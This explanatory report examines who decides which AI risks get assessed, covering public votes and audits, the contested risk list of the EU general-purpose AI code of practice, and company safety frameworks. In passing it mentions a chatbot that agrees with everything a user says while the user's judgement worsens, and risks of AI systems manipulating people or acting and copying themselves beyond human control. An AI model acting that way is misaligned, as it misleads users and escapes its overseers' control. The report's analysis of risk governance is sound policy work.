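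Participants completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". A website showed them two endings at a time, and they chose one or wrote their own. The organisers had written 92 endings in advance, to find risks for which researchers could develop evaluations (tests of a model's behaviour). Participants added another 44 that passed moderation. The website then ranked all 136 by how often participants chose them.

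Participants wrote all five of the top endings. The top one was that people should fully understand these systems, because relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". In the other four, they asked for enough regulation, controls on false and violent content, AI that helps people rather than hurting them, and openness from developers.

Citizens.is, which is connected with the voting platform, cites this result as evidence that the public "expanded" the experts' agenda. If participants' endings had been no more popular than the organisers', they would have had only about a 0.3% chance of taking all five top places. But endings added during a vote tend to collect fewer votes, so their scores are less reliable and more likely to be very high or very low. Participants probably also wrote the two endings that came last, judging by the wording, and one of these was a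 call to scrap regulations and let AI "run wild".

The winning ending, overreliance, was also a known risk. OpenAI replied that it had already discussed overreliance in its safety document for GPT-4, and agreed that the problem needed more thorough evaluation. The vote therefore suggests that people wanted the company to give this risk more weight.

Six participants who had volunteered for further discussion then met OpenAI staff. One feared that, just as many people can no longer find their way without satellite navigation, people who use chatbots would stop thinking for themselves. She said she could see herself "falling into that same trap". Another worried that governments would come to rely on AI for their decisions. The organisers used this discussion to work out what a test of overreliance might measure, such as whether users accept the same false statements more often from a model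 than from a person.

The organisers had planned the exercise around evaluations, but the participants cared most about oversight, public understanding and governance. As a result, only one of the report's six recommendations called for new evaluations. The rest included monitoring models after release and sharing data on how people use them.

### Patients, teachers and parents as auditors

A poll of 1,000 people can rank worries about AI in general, but it provides little information about any particular system. The Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) project, a £3.5 million programme led by the University of Glasgow, works with much smaller groups that examine one system in detail.

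The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes a study in which researchers held workshops on two AI systems with 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents, none of them AI experts. NHS Scotland uses the first system, SPARRA, to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The second is a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers.

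Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, report that participants named impacts "not considered in current risk/harm taxonomies". Some of the participants' points also seemed new to the systems' developers. Participants found it much harder to decide how to measure an impact than to name one, although step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures helped. A developer can easily leave a harm out of scope if nobody knows how to measure it.

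The researchers initially focused on harms, but participants wanted to record benefits too. Participants also disliked having to give each aspect of a system a pass or a fail, and asked for a third option for results that were neither. The project released a free auditing tool in February 2026, and the team continues to refine it. The tool still gives a pass or fail, although each participant sets the criteria, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026).

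*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawaiʻi, points out that researchers have done more to recruit ordinary users as auditors than to design auditing tools for particular communities and the harms they experience.

### How lay lists differ from expert lists

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of lay and expert lists of AI harms, used existing Reddit posts instead of asking people questions. It started with 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. The model then sorted the complaints into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without seeing any existing list.

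Two of the researchers checked the Reddit list against the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list with 24 types of risk. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of them, partly covered eight and missed three. The missed risks included the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power. The list also covered cyberattacks but did not mention weapons development. Some people had posted about such subjects, but too few for them to get their own entries.

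Reddit users also described harms that the MIT list lacks:

- pay algorithms that treat gig workers, such as delivery drivers, unequally;
- companies that train models on customers' data without proper consent;
- extra work for staff whose employers adopt AI before it is ready;
- grief when a company shuts down or alters an AI companion.

Rowe and colleagues didn't count how many of their 47 subcategories were new, and a list that long will almost always include something not named in a list of 24. An expert could reasonably file gig workers' pay under discrimination or inequality. Grief over losing a companion chatbot is a stronger example of a gap, because an assessor who tests whether users become too dependent on a chatbot may never ask what happens to them when it disappears.

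In a check of 100 posts, about 30% of those the model had labelled as AI harms were mislabelled. Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the list probably leaves out harms to people who seldom post there, such as elderly benefit claimants.

An earlier survey, *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), recruited people more carefully, drawing 295 Americans from an online panel, spread across five ethnic and two age groups. Participants described a use of AI and then imagined what would happen if someone misused it or it worked badly. They raised some harms that the researchers thought complemented expert lists, including a loss of trust in institutions. One participant expected a faulty medical system to make patients trust their doctors less. About 6% mentioned human extinction as a result of misuse, but fewer than 2% mentioned harm to the environment,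 which is a standard entry on expert lists.

People's occupations also affect which harms they name. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) asked people to write scenarios about generative AI in the news. Content creators and technology developers brought up the financial position of people working in the industry and the moral compromises it forces on them, which were missing from earlier assessment frameworks.

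Only one of these comparisons put the same questions to experts and the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public to rate 71 statements about AI in ten years' time. A negative score means the group thought the risk or benefit was low.

| In ten years, AI… | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Benefit: experts | Benefit: public |
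|---|---|---|---|---|
| understands and empathises with emotions | −1.0% | 29.1% | 19.2% | −6.3% |
| controls what and how we learn | 25.5% | 37.6% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| can optimise itself | 30.4% | 43.0% | 58.0% | 11.6% |

The public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts in all three statements. The two groups' risk ratings differed most on the statement about emotions, and their benefit ratings differed most on the one about AI that can optimise itself. But everyone rated a list that the researchers had written, so the survey can't show which risks either group would have added. In the oil terminal example, villagers who had to rank ten ways a storage tank could fail would have no way to mention ships.

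Experts face the same limit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists assessed a fixed set of risks, and their comments indicated that the framing had affected their ratings. A fairer test of which risks experts and lay people notice would give both groups the same open question and the same amount of time, and coders would sort the answers without knowing who wrote them.

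### How the presentation changes the answers

People name a wider range of harms when the organiser helps them imagine the system in use. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports an experiment that compared people who saw no story, people who read one, and people who read and discussed one. The researchers sorted the harms people named into 17 types and measured their spread with Shannon entropy, which rises when the answers cover more types more evenly.

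The entropy of the answers was 2.33 without a story, 2.93 with one and 3.70 with a story and discussion, equivalent to answers spread evenly over about five, eight and 13 types of harm. Without a story, 79% of the answers were about damage to health, loss of services or benefits, or invasion of privacy. Only people who discussed a story mentioned cultural harms, political harms or violence that technology makes easier.

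If an organiser shows people a bare description of a product and they list only a few worries, the organiser can't conclude that they have no others. Stories have a drawback too, because their writers can draw attention to some harms and away from others.

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans realistic scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso. Eight specialists had checked which kind of failure each of the 24 scenarios illustrated. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed failures that began earlier, such as a developer collecting training data improperly.

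People may also stop looking for problems once they trust a system. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people through posters and mailing lists at the University of Glasgow, paid them £40 each and asked them to audit a search engine. It could rank Wikipedia pages by matching words or by using a neural model that interpreted meaning. For the search "famous doctor", the neural model put far more relevant pages near the top.

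The participants identified a range of possible harms, including effects on what people know and on how groups are represented. But they did not notice that Rezk and colleagues had manipulated one of the rankings. The researchers attribute this to the trust that the more convincing model had built up. Participants asked to see the whole search process, from the collection of documents to the ranking rules, and wanted a way to seek redress.

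Users may not notice that an AI system is harming them. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits depend on people reporting a bad experience, and so can miss harms that arise from how someone interacts with a personalised system. For example, someone whose chatbot agrees with everything they say may enjoy the conversation while their judgement gets worse. Public exercises therefore complement expert testing best where people can feel or see the harm.

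### Who decides which answers count

Critics of public participation argue that the sponsor chooses the question, discards awkward answers and then claims public support for whatever it does. AI auditors interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) thought they needed to involve affected people to find every harm, but also warned of tokenism and "participation washing".

The critics have a good example in the OpenAI exercise. Under moderation rules announced in advance, the organisers could remove statements that they "could not action on". Their example was a participant's view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. Removing that view is like removing the option of not building the project from an environmental assessment.

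Mun and colleagues described a general-purpose AI much like today's chatbots to survey participants, and 13.9% said it should not exist. If the same share of the 1,000 people in the OpenAI vote agreed, about 139 of them held an opinion they could not vote for. This is only a rough estimate, because the two samples and questions differed.

Mun and colleagues also asked participants what would happen if nobody developed the use of AI they had described. These answers were better predictors of whether participants wanted the use developed than their answers about the effects of developing it. An organiser who leaves out this question may miss much of what drives people's opinions.

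Other organisers have limited the answers in less obvious ways. In 2026, the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health professions in the UK, brought together 17 service users, 16 regulators and a few others to discuss AI in care. It chose the four main questions itself, and one was what should be in place "to enable responsible AI adoption". That question covered the conditions for using AI, but not whether to use it at all.

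In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), researchers gave each participant a story about one type of harm and asked who could prevent it. They set aside and separately examined proposals that were not government or company policies, such as families helping relatives addicted to AI-generated content.

Even a sensible research decision can exclude a subject that people care about. Li and colleagues left the resources that AI consumes out of their scenarios because a single conversation with a chatbot rarely reveals them. Members of Project Save the World, a Canadian peace group, studied AI risk together for five weeks in late 2025 (Peace Magazine, *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The first of their recommendations concerns the water and energy that data centres use (Peace Magazine, *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final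 Recommendations*, 2026). The members had volunteered, so they don't represent the public.

The organisers of the OpenAI vote can reasonably defend removing calls to abandon AI, because they wanted results that a company could use and a developer is unlikely to act on such a call. The Collective Intelligence Project also published its moderation rules and an example of what it removed, which lets outsiders criticise the decision. However, a developer can decide not to release a particular model, so the organisers could have kept objections of that narrower kind in the vote.

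### What the sponsors did with the results

In its reply to the 2023 vote, OpenAI listed work already under way, such as grants for experiments in public input and a network of outside testers, and said it was committed to research in line with the recommendations. It did not name a new test or set a deadline. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. This overlaps with what the participants had asked for, but the more likely reason for the change is that a family had sued the company two months earlier over their son's suicide.

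PHAWM's tool also leaves the decision to the organisation that starts the audit. That organisation describes the system, invites the participants, collects their findings and draws up any action plan. Public Health Scotland took part in the project, but the University of Glasgow reports no change to SPARRA as a result of the workshops.

Developers often involve outsiders too late to affect the main choices. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found that developers mostly involved them while testing a prototype (42%) or checking how easy a product was to use (41%). Even when outsiders joined earlier, developers usually just consulted a small number of them a few times.

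The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed a process that gave developers a stronger reason to listen to patients. It worked with the NHS AI Lab on a planned national collection of medical images, which developers would need permission to use. Under the institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022), a team seeking the images first works through the possible harms of its system, then discusses them in a participatory workshop. The decision on access comes after the workshop, so a team that ignored patients' concerns could risk losing the data it needed. The assessment is published after that decision.

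The institute based the design on a literature review and twenty interviews, according to techUK's *Event round-up*. The NHS Transformation Directorate's *governing the use of data for ai* later said that the NHS was testing the process on access to medical images, such as those in a database of Covid-19 chest scans. There is little public evidence that a workshop changed an application or led the NHS to refuse one, so the process is more useful as a model than as proof that the approach works.

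The Collective Intelligence Project has since expanded its work, holding six "Global Dialogues" in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. It balanced the samples across groups, and the discussions exposed participants to disagreement and trade-offs. People in many countries worried about fairness and misinformation, and wanted explanations and a way to challenge decisions. These concerns were already familiar to experts. A less familiar result was that 13.7% of participants said someone they knew had had a deeply concerning or "reality-distorting" experience with AI.

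The Collective Intelligence Project says in *Democracy and AI* that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to question their assumptions and shape their plans for testing. It doesn't identify any test that these bodies added. It lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its partners and Google's charitable arm among its funders, so it has an interest in presenting cooperation with companies as a success. A reader who runs a rival platform complained below the post that the Project controls the topics, participants and sessions too tightly.

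The clearest changes concern how models behave. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes how about 1,000 Americans helped write a set of principles on which Anthropic then trained a model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken a principle about respecting disability rights from this research. OpenAI later asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour it wants. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reports that the answers informed changes to the Model Spec.

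These exercises affected company policy, but they did not require either developer to assess a risk it had left out. A company can adopt a principle about disability, for example, without testing how often its model fails disabled users.

The Collective Intelligence Project had more control over scope when it ran the tests itself. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, it worked with local civil society groups to test chatbots on practical questions about voting and civic life. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the testers provided local context. The groups didn't need a developer's permission to run these tests, but developers didn't have to fix the problems they found.

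## How the list of risks in the EU code for general-purpose AI was contested

OpenAI did not have to test for any of the risks that the public ranked in 2023. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. From November 2024 to July 2025, civil society groups, companies and politicians argued over which risks belonged in the code. The drafters published every version, so anyone can check what changed and when.

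### The code and its drafters

The Act presumes that a model falls under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It defines a systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other firms build on the models.

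Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance in other ways. By August 2025, the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, chose independent experts to write the code. The chairs responsible for the safety chapter were the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), about 1,000 stakeholders took part, including representatives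 of national governments and observers from outside Europe.

Only these participants and observers could send written comments on the drafts. In practice, someone wrongly rejected for a job by an AI system would have needed an organisation to speak for them. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and downstream firms in the last round.

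Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, and they sent 354 submissions. The chairs published the second draft three weeks after the deadline, so they would have had to read about 17 submissions a day to get through them all. They admitted that the second draft mainly clarified the text and added detail, and warned that they might not yet have dealt with the passages they had left unchanged.

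### Four versions of the list

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Treatment of other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Companies "may" identify more, such as large-scale privacy infringements |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Companies commit to considering a second list, which includes privacy and child sexual abuse material |
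| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Companies consider a second list "as appropriate"; discrimination is now on it |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Companies compile a list from five types of risk, then decide which are systemic |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) left several questions open, including how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, objected that the code's list of risks gave too little weight to proven harms to fundamental rights and too much to theoretical safety risks.

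The chairs answered the open question in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) by putting both kinds of image on a second list of risks, which companies had to consider but not necessarily assess. This was a modest step forward for privacy and abusive images, where the earlier wording had been "may".

The chairs also published the criteria they had used to choose the main list. Besides the legal definition, they asked whether international bodies already recognised the risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether anyone had shown that at least parts of it could be assessed. A harm that nobody has learned to measure fails the last test. The patients, teachers and parents in the PHAWM workshops found measuring a harm much harder than naming it, so this criterion makes it harder to include the kind of risk that lay people are most likely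 to add. The chairs dropped these practical criteria in March because they might change and could depend on each company's situation.

The AI Office added a note to the second draft suggesting that the list of risks might belong in its guidelines instead, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for companies that sign the code and those that don't. If it had moved the list, the participants would have lost their main opportunity to argue about it.

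### Why the chairs made discrimination optional

Large-scale discrimination was on the compulsory list in both 2024 drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved it to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", which also included threats to privacy, free expression, the environment and democratic processes. A company had to assess one of these risks only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

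The chairs gave two reasons for removing risks from the compulsory list. They wanted the list to focus on risks specific to those capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. They also considered the removed risks serious, but thought other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation and its rules for online platforms, dealt with them better.

The change also affected risk tiers and outside review. For each compulsory risk, a company had to define risk tiers, including one it would consider unacceptable. A passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* shows that the chairs made these tiers optional for all other risks. Outside assessors would examine only the risks that the company had selected. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that nothing required assessors to look for omissions in that selection.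 If a company left out discrimination, a thorough independent review could therefore still fail to mention it.

### The objections

In late March 2025, eight negotiators of the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, from four political groups. The eighth, Carme Artigas, was a former Spanish minister who had represented the national governments. They wrote that they had never intended to let companies choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and they urged Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

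The negotiators argued that the chairs had confused the question of which developers have extra duties with the question of which risks those developers must assess. The Act uses a model's capabilities or reach to decide the first question. Once a model meets that test, the negotiators thought, its developer must assess every risk the model poses to health, safety, rights or society. The chairs also applied a capability test to each risk.

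Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the children's rights group 5Rights and the Ada Lovelace Institute, sent a similar letter, which appears in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They urged Virkkunen to ensure that the code put fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on "the list of types of systemic risk". They also criticised the chairs' argument that the code should build on safety frameworks that many companies already used. They found that only one of the frameworks the chairs had cited tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully. If the code followed existing frameworks, companies would be judged by their own earlier choices about which risks to cover.

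The Act's wording favours the chairs on one point, because its definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The objectors' best legal argument is recital 110, in the Act's introduction, which gives bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of what these models could cause. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override the law's articles.

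Neither text makes clear what "specific to" means. It can hardly mean that only the most advanced models pose the risk, because cyber offence has been on every version of the list, and much weaker models can help write malicious software. If it means that the danger grows as models become more capable, some kinds of discrimination may qualify. CDT cited research on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is a reason to test for discrimination instead of ruling it out in advance, though it does not show that all discrimination grows with scale.

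CDT also checked whether other laws would fill the gap:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and only to certain high-risk ones. The maker of such a system may be unable to correct a bias that comes from the underlying model.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
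- The Digital Markets Act covers companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and requires no assessment of fundamental rights.
- Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators have to decide case by case.

This is persuasive evidence that the other laws leave gaps, though it doesn't prove that a model developer can always fill them. Whether a biased model harms a job applicant depends partly on how an employer uses it. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators can hold to one safety standard without certifying every car that contains them. The comparison works better for faults that appear in many products, such as prejudice against a dialect, than for harm from one employer's decisions.

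CDT also pointed out an inconsistency between the March draft and the Act. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents, which include violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the draft, a developer might have had to report such a violation without ever having assessed the risk of it.

### What industry wanted

Companies wanted a narrower code. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the chairs to make harmful manipulation optional as well. It argues that manipulation depends heavily on how someone deploys a model, that developers can't easily measure it in the model alone, and that the AI Act already bans manipulative systems.

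The chairs had given a similar reason for removing discrimination, that other laws covered it. But they kept manipulation on the compulsory list, so industry did not get everything it asked for. The chairs may have thought that a model's power to persuade depends more directly on its capabilities than discrimination does.

The same submission proposed testing multilingual models only in the languages their developers claim to support. The assessment would then have covered fewer groups of people, because models can often answer in languages their developers never advertised. Someone who used such a model in Maltese, for example, might have had no tests in that language to rely on.

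Trade associations focused on who would carry out the assessments. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, which represents technology companies, called the external assessments burdensome, and that DOT Europe, an internet lobby group, said the Act did not require them. In May, EuroISPA (2025) published a joint industry statement with the same complaint. The dispute matters for scope because independent assessors have less reason than the developer to accept a scope that suits the developer.

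### What the final text requires

The final chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out two ways for a risk to enter an assessment. Four "specified" risks, in Appendix 1.4, always do: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 2.1, companies must also search for other systemic risks in three steps:

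1. They list the model's possible systemic risks, starting from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. They analyse the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. They decide which of these risks are systemic.

Appendix 1.1 gives examples that companies "will draw upon" in the first step. They include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Public mental health and the concentration of power have been added since March. The addition of public mental health gives developers a reason to ask whether their chatbots could harm users psychologically.

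The second step removes many of these risks. Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk: it must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

Suppose a developer preparing to release a new model writes on its list of risks that employers might use the model to sort job applications and that it might mark down people who write in certain dialects. If the developer then finds the same bias in its older, weaker models, it can conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and stop assessing it. If its tests show that the bias gets worse as models grow, the risk will be much harder to drop, because the code treats growth with capability as a sign that a risk is systemic. But nothing in the first step clearly obliges the developer to run those tests, so it may never find out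 whether the bias gets worse.

If the developer identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it must describe scenarios in which the harm could happen, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and set criteria for accepting the risk. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. For risks outside the four that the code specifies, the developer can use other criteria if capability tiers are unsuitable. This exception helps with the problem Ziosi and colleagues describe, that tests of a model's performance don't reveal risks to fundamental rights.

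The developer reports all this to the AI Office in a model report, which must describe how the developer looked for risks of the five types. The code does not expressly require a reason for each risk that the developer considered and dropped. The US Department of Energy kept considerable discretion, but it tells its staff to record where they set the limits of an assessment and how they chose them. A similar rule in the code would let the AI Office see at once that a company had dropped discrimination from its list of risks, and on what evidence.

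The wording of the four compulsory risks also changed. In March, the definition of harmful manipulation included large-scale fraud and covered manipulative techniques whether or not the AI system's provider intended them. The final definition keeps the same heading but no longer mentions fraud, and it covers the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A company could now more easily argue that the definition excludes a chatbot that misleads users without any strategy.

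### Who can add a risk to a company's list

When a company compiles its list, it must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel that advises the office, and initiatives the office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. It must also consider serious incidents, near misses and what it learns from monitoring the model after release.

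Affected people have no such standing. In March, the chairs had listed the "knowledge and views" of groups likely to be affected among the things a company might consider when selecting further risks. Measure 2.1 omits that phrase. Another measure still lists interviews with lay people and community consultations as one of eight examples of ways to gather background information, but a company can choose web searches and literature reviews instead. Regular dialogue with affected people is also only an example of how to monitor a model after release.

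The final text did widen this kind of research in one way, by dropping the March draft's limit to effects on people in the EU. A company could therefore consult workers in Kenya as well as job applicants in France about its model.

A company's framework must also describe whether and how outside input influences its decision to proceed with a model. As with Canada's questionnaire, the answer may be that outside input has no influence.

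Independent researchers are better placed than the general public to contest the list of risks. Companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model after release, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, and must publish the criteria for choosing them. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. But the code ties this access to the systemic risks that the company has identified (Samwald et al.). A researcher who suspects that the company has left out a risk can apply, but has no clear claim to access for testing it.

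A women's shelter that sees clients harmed by fake intimate images could write to the AI Office, which might pass the information on. It could also publish its evidence, but the company might not read it. The Act gives downstream firms a right to complain and the scientific panel a right to raise alerts, but the shelter has neither right.

### What moved between March and July

| Question | Third draft, March | Final code, July |
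|---|---|---|
| Must companies look for risks to fundamental rights? | They consider them "as appropriate" | Yes, when they compile their list |
| Must the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities? | Yes | Yes |
| Must they set a limit for a further risk once they identify it? | Risk tiers are optional | Yes, with tiers or other criteria |
| Does the rule on identifying risks name affected groups' views? | Yes, as one possible consideration | No |
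| Must they always assess discrimination? | No | No |

The search for risks became wider, but the test for keeping a risk barely changed. The chairs also added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk, which makes it harder for a company to claim that rights have nothing to do with capabilities. By the standard used for environmental assessments, though, the code has not yet widened the scope of the assessment, because companies can list discrimination without analysing it.

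The first draft of the code, published in November 2024, would have required every signatory to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final code gives fundamental rights less weight than that draft did, although the objectors regained part of what they had lost in March 2025.

The civil society groups can probably take credit for the inclusion of fundamental rights. Considering risks to those rights was optional in March. The letters asked for them to be on the list of types of systemic risk, and in July "risks to fundamental rights" was one of five types in the appendix. The new text is close to what the groups had requested. The chairs had explained their changes in notes throughout the second and third drafts, but the final chapter has no such notes, so nobody can trace the change to a particular letter. The negotiators may have had more influence than the civil society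 groups, since they could speak with authority about the Act's purpose and had asked the Commission to reject a weak code. The Commission's own lawyers may also have worried about a code that appeared to contradict recital 110.

It is harder to say who persuaded the chairs to drop discrimination. The civil society groups wrote in their letter that they feared the chairs were "under huge pressure" to shorten the code so that more companies would sign. Industry wanted a shorter list, but the legal reason the chairs gave is plausible enough to explain the change without pressure.

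### The code in use

Public documents reveal little about which further risks companies have identified. Companies send full model reports to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company may have listed discrimination, analysed it and rejected it without the public knowing.

Companies' published safety policies give some indirect evidence of the code's influence. In September 2025, two months after the final code, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, one of the four compulsory risks, to its safety framework. This may show that the fixed list influences what companies assess, but it isn't evidence about the open-ended search for other risks. In October, OpenAI announced tests for emotional reliance. These concern mental health, which the code names as an example, but a company can test for a harm without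 treating it as a systemic risk under the code.

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. For disputes about scope, the power to request information may be the most useful. The AI Office could ask every signatory for the list it compiled under Measure 2.1 and its reasons for dropping any of the risks, then compare the answers. If one company had found that discrimination grew with scale and another had dismissed the risk without testing, the AI Office would have good grounds to question the second.

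A formal decision against a company that wrongly left out a risk to fundamental rights would have more effect, because it would have to explain what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" means. The company could appeal to the EU's courts, whose interpretation would also bind developers that never signed the code. Objectors may get another chance to change the list itself when the AI Office reviews the code. In the third draft, the chairs recommended a review every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027.

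## Who sets the scope of company frameworks and safety cases

Developers of frontier AI largely choose which risks to assess, apart from the four that the EU code makes compulsory. Outsiders can see those choices mainly in the companies' own safety frameworks, safety cases and, at Anthropic, periodic risk reports. Teams of experts have begun to review these documents closely. The people who might be harmed did not choose the reviewers, so it matters whether the experts notice the omissions that those people would notice.

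### What twelve frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so when SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, compared the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher made the first assessment of most criteria, another assessed corporate governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

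The median company scored 18% overall. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors. The table gives each company's overall score and its scores on the points most directly relevant to scope.

| Company | Overall | Covers known risks | Justifies exclusions | Looks for unknown risks | Consults the public or regulators |
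|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
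| Naver | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Eleven companies scored 0% on consultation. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums, neither of which involves the public or a regulator.

None of the 65 criteria measures whether affected people helped to choose the risks. The consultation criterion concerns risk tolerance, meaning how much risk a company will accept, so a company could get a perfect score on it and still choose its list of risks alone. The criterion also counts for less than one percentage point of the overall score.

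Stelling and colleagues also had to choose which risks to count when they judged how well each framework covers known risks. For chatbots, they looked for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, which are essentially the four compulsory risks in the EU code. DeepMind's framework scored 75% for covering all four, although it sets no threshold for discrimination or loss of privacy. A job applicant worried about biased software could not use that score to find out whether the framework addresses bias.

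The scores for unknown risks are the lowest in the risk identification part of the study. To score well, a company had to commit to searching for new kinds of danger before release and explain who would search and with what resources. Nine companies scored 0%. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA got a little credit for saying that their tests might reveal new or emerging risks. Meta did better on risks that appear after release, because it holds workshops with experts and may add "entirely new risk domains". But it adds a risk only if a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so a lesser harm could go unassessed for a long time.

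Companies also rarely explain why they leave a risk out. Cohere, however, says it excludes nuclear and radiological risks, and AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control, because it considers the studies of these dangers methodologically immature. Stelling and colleagues scored this explanation at only 10%, but objectors at least have a claim to dispute. The chairs of the EU code used a similar test for a time.

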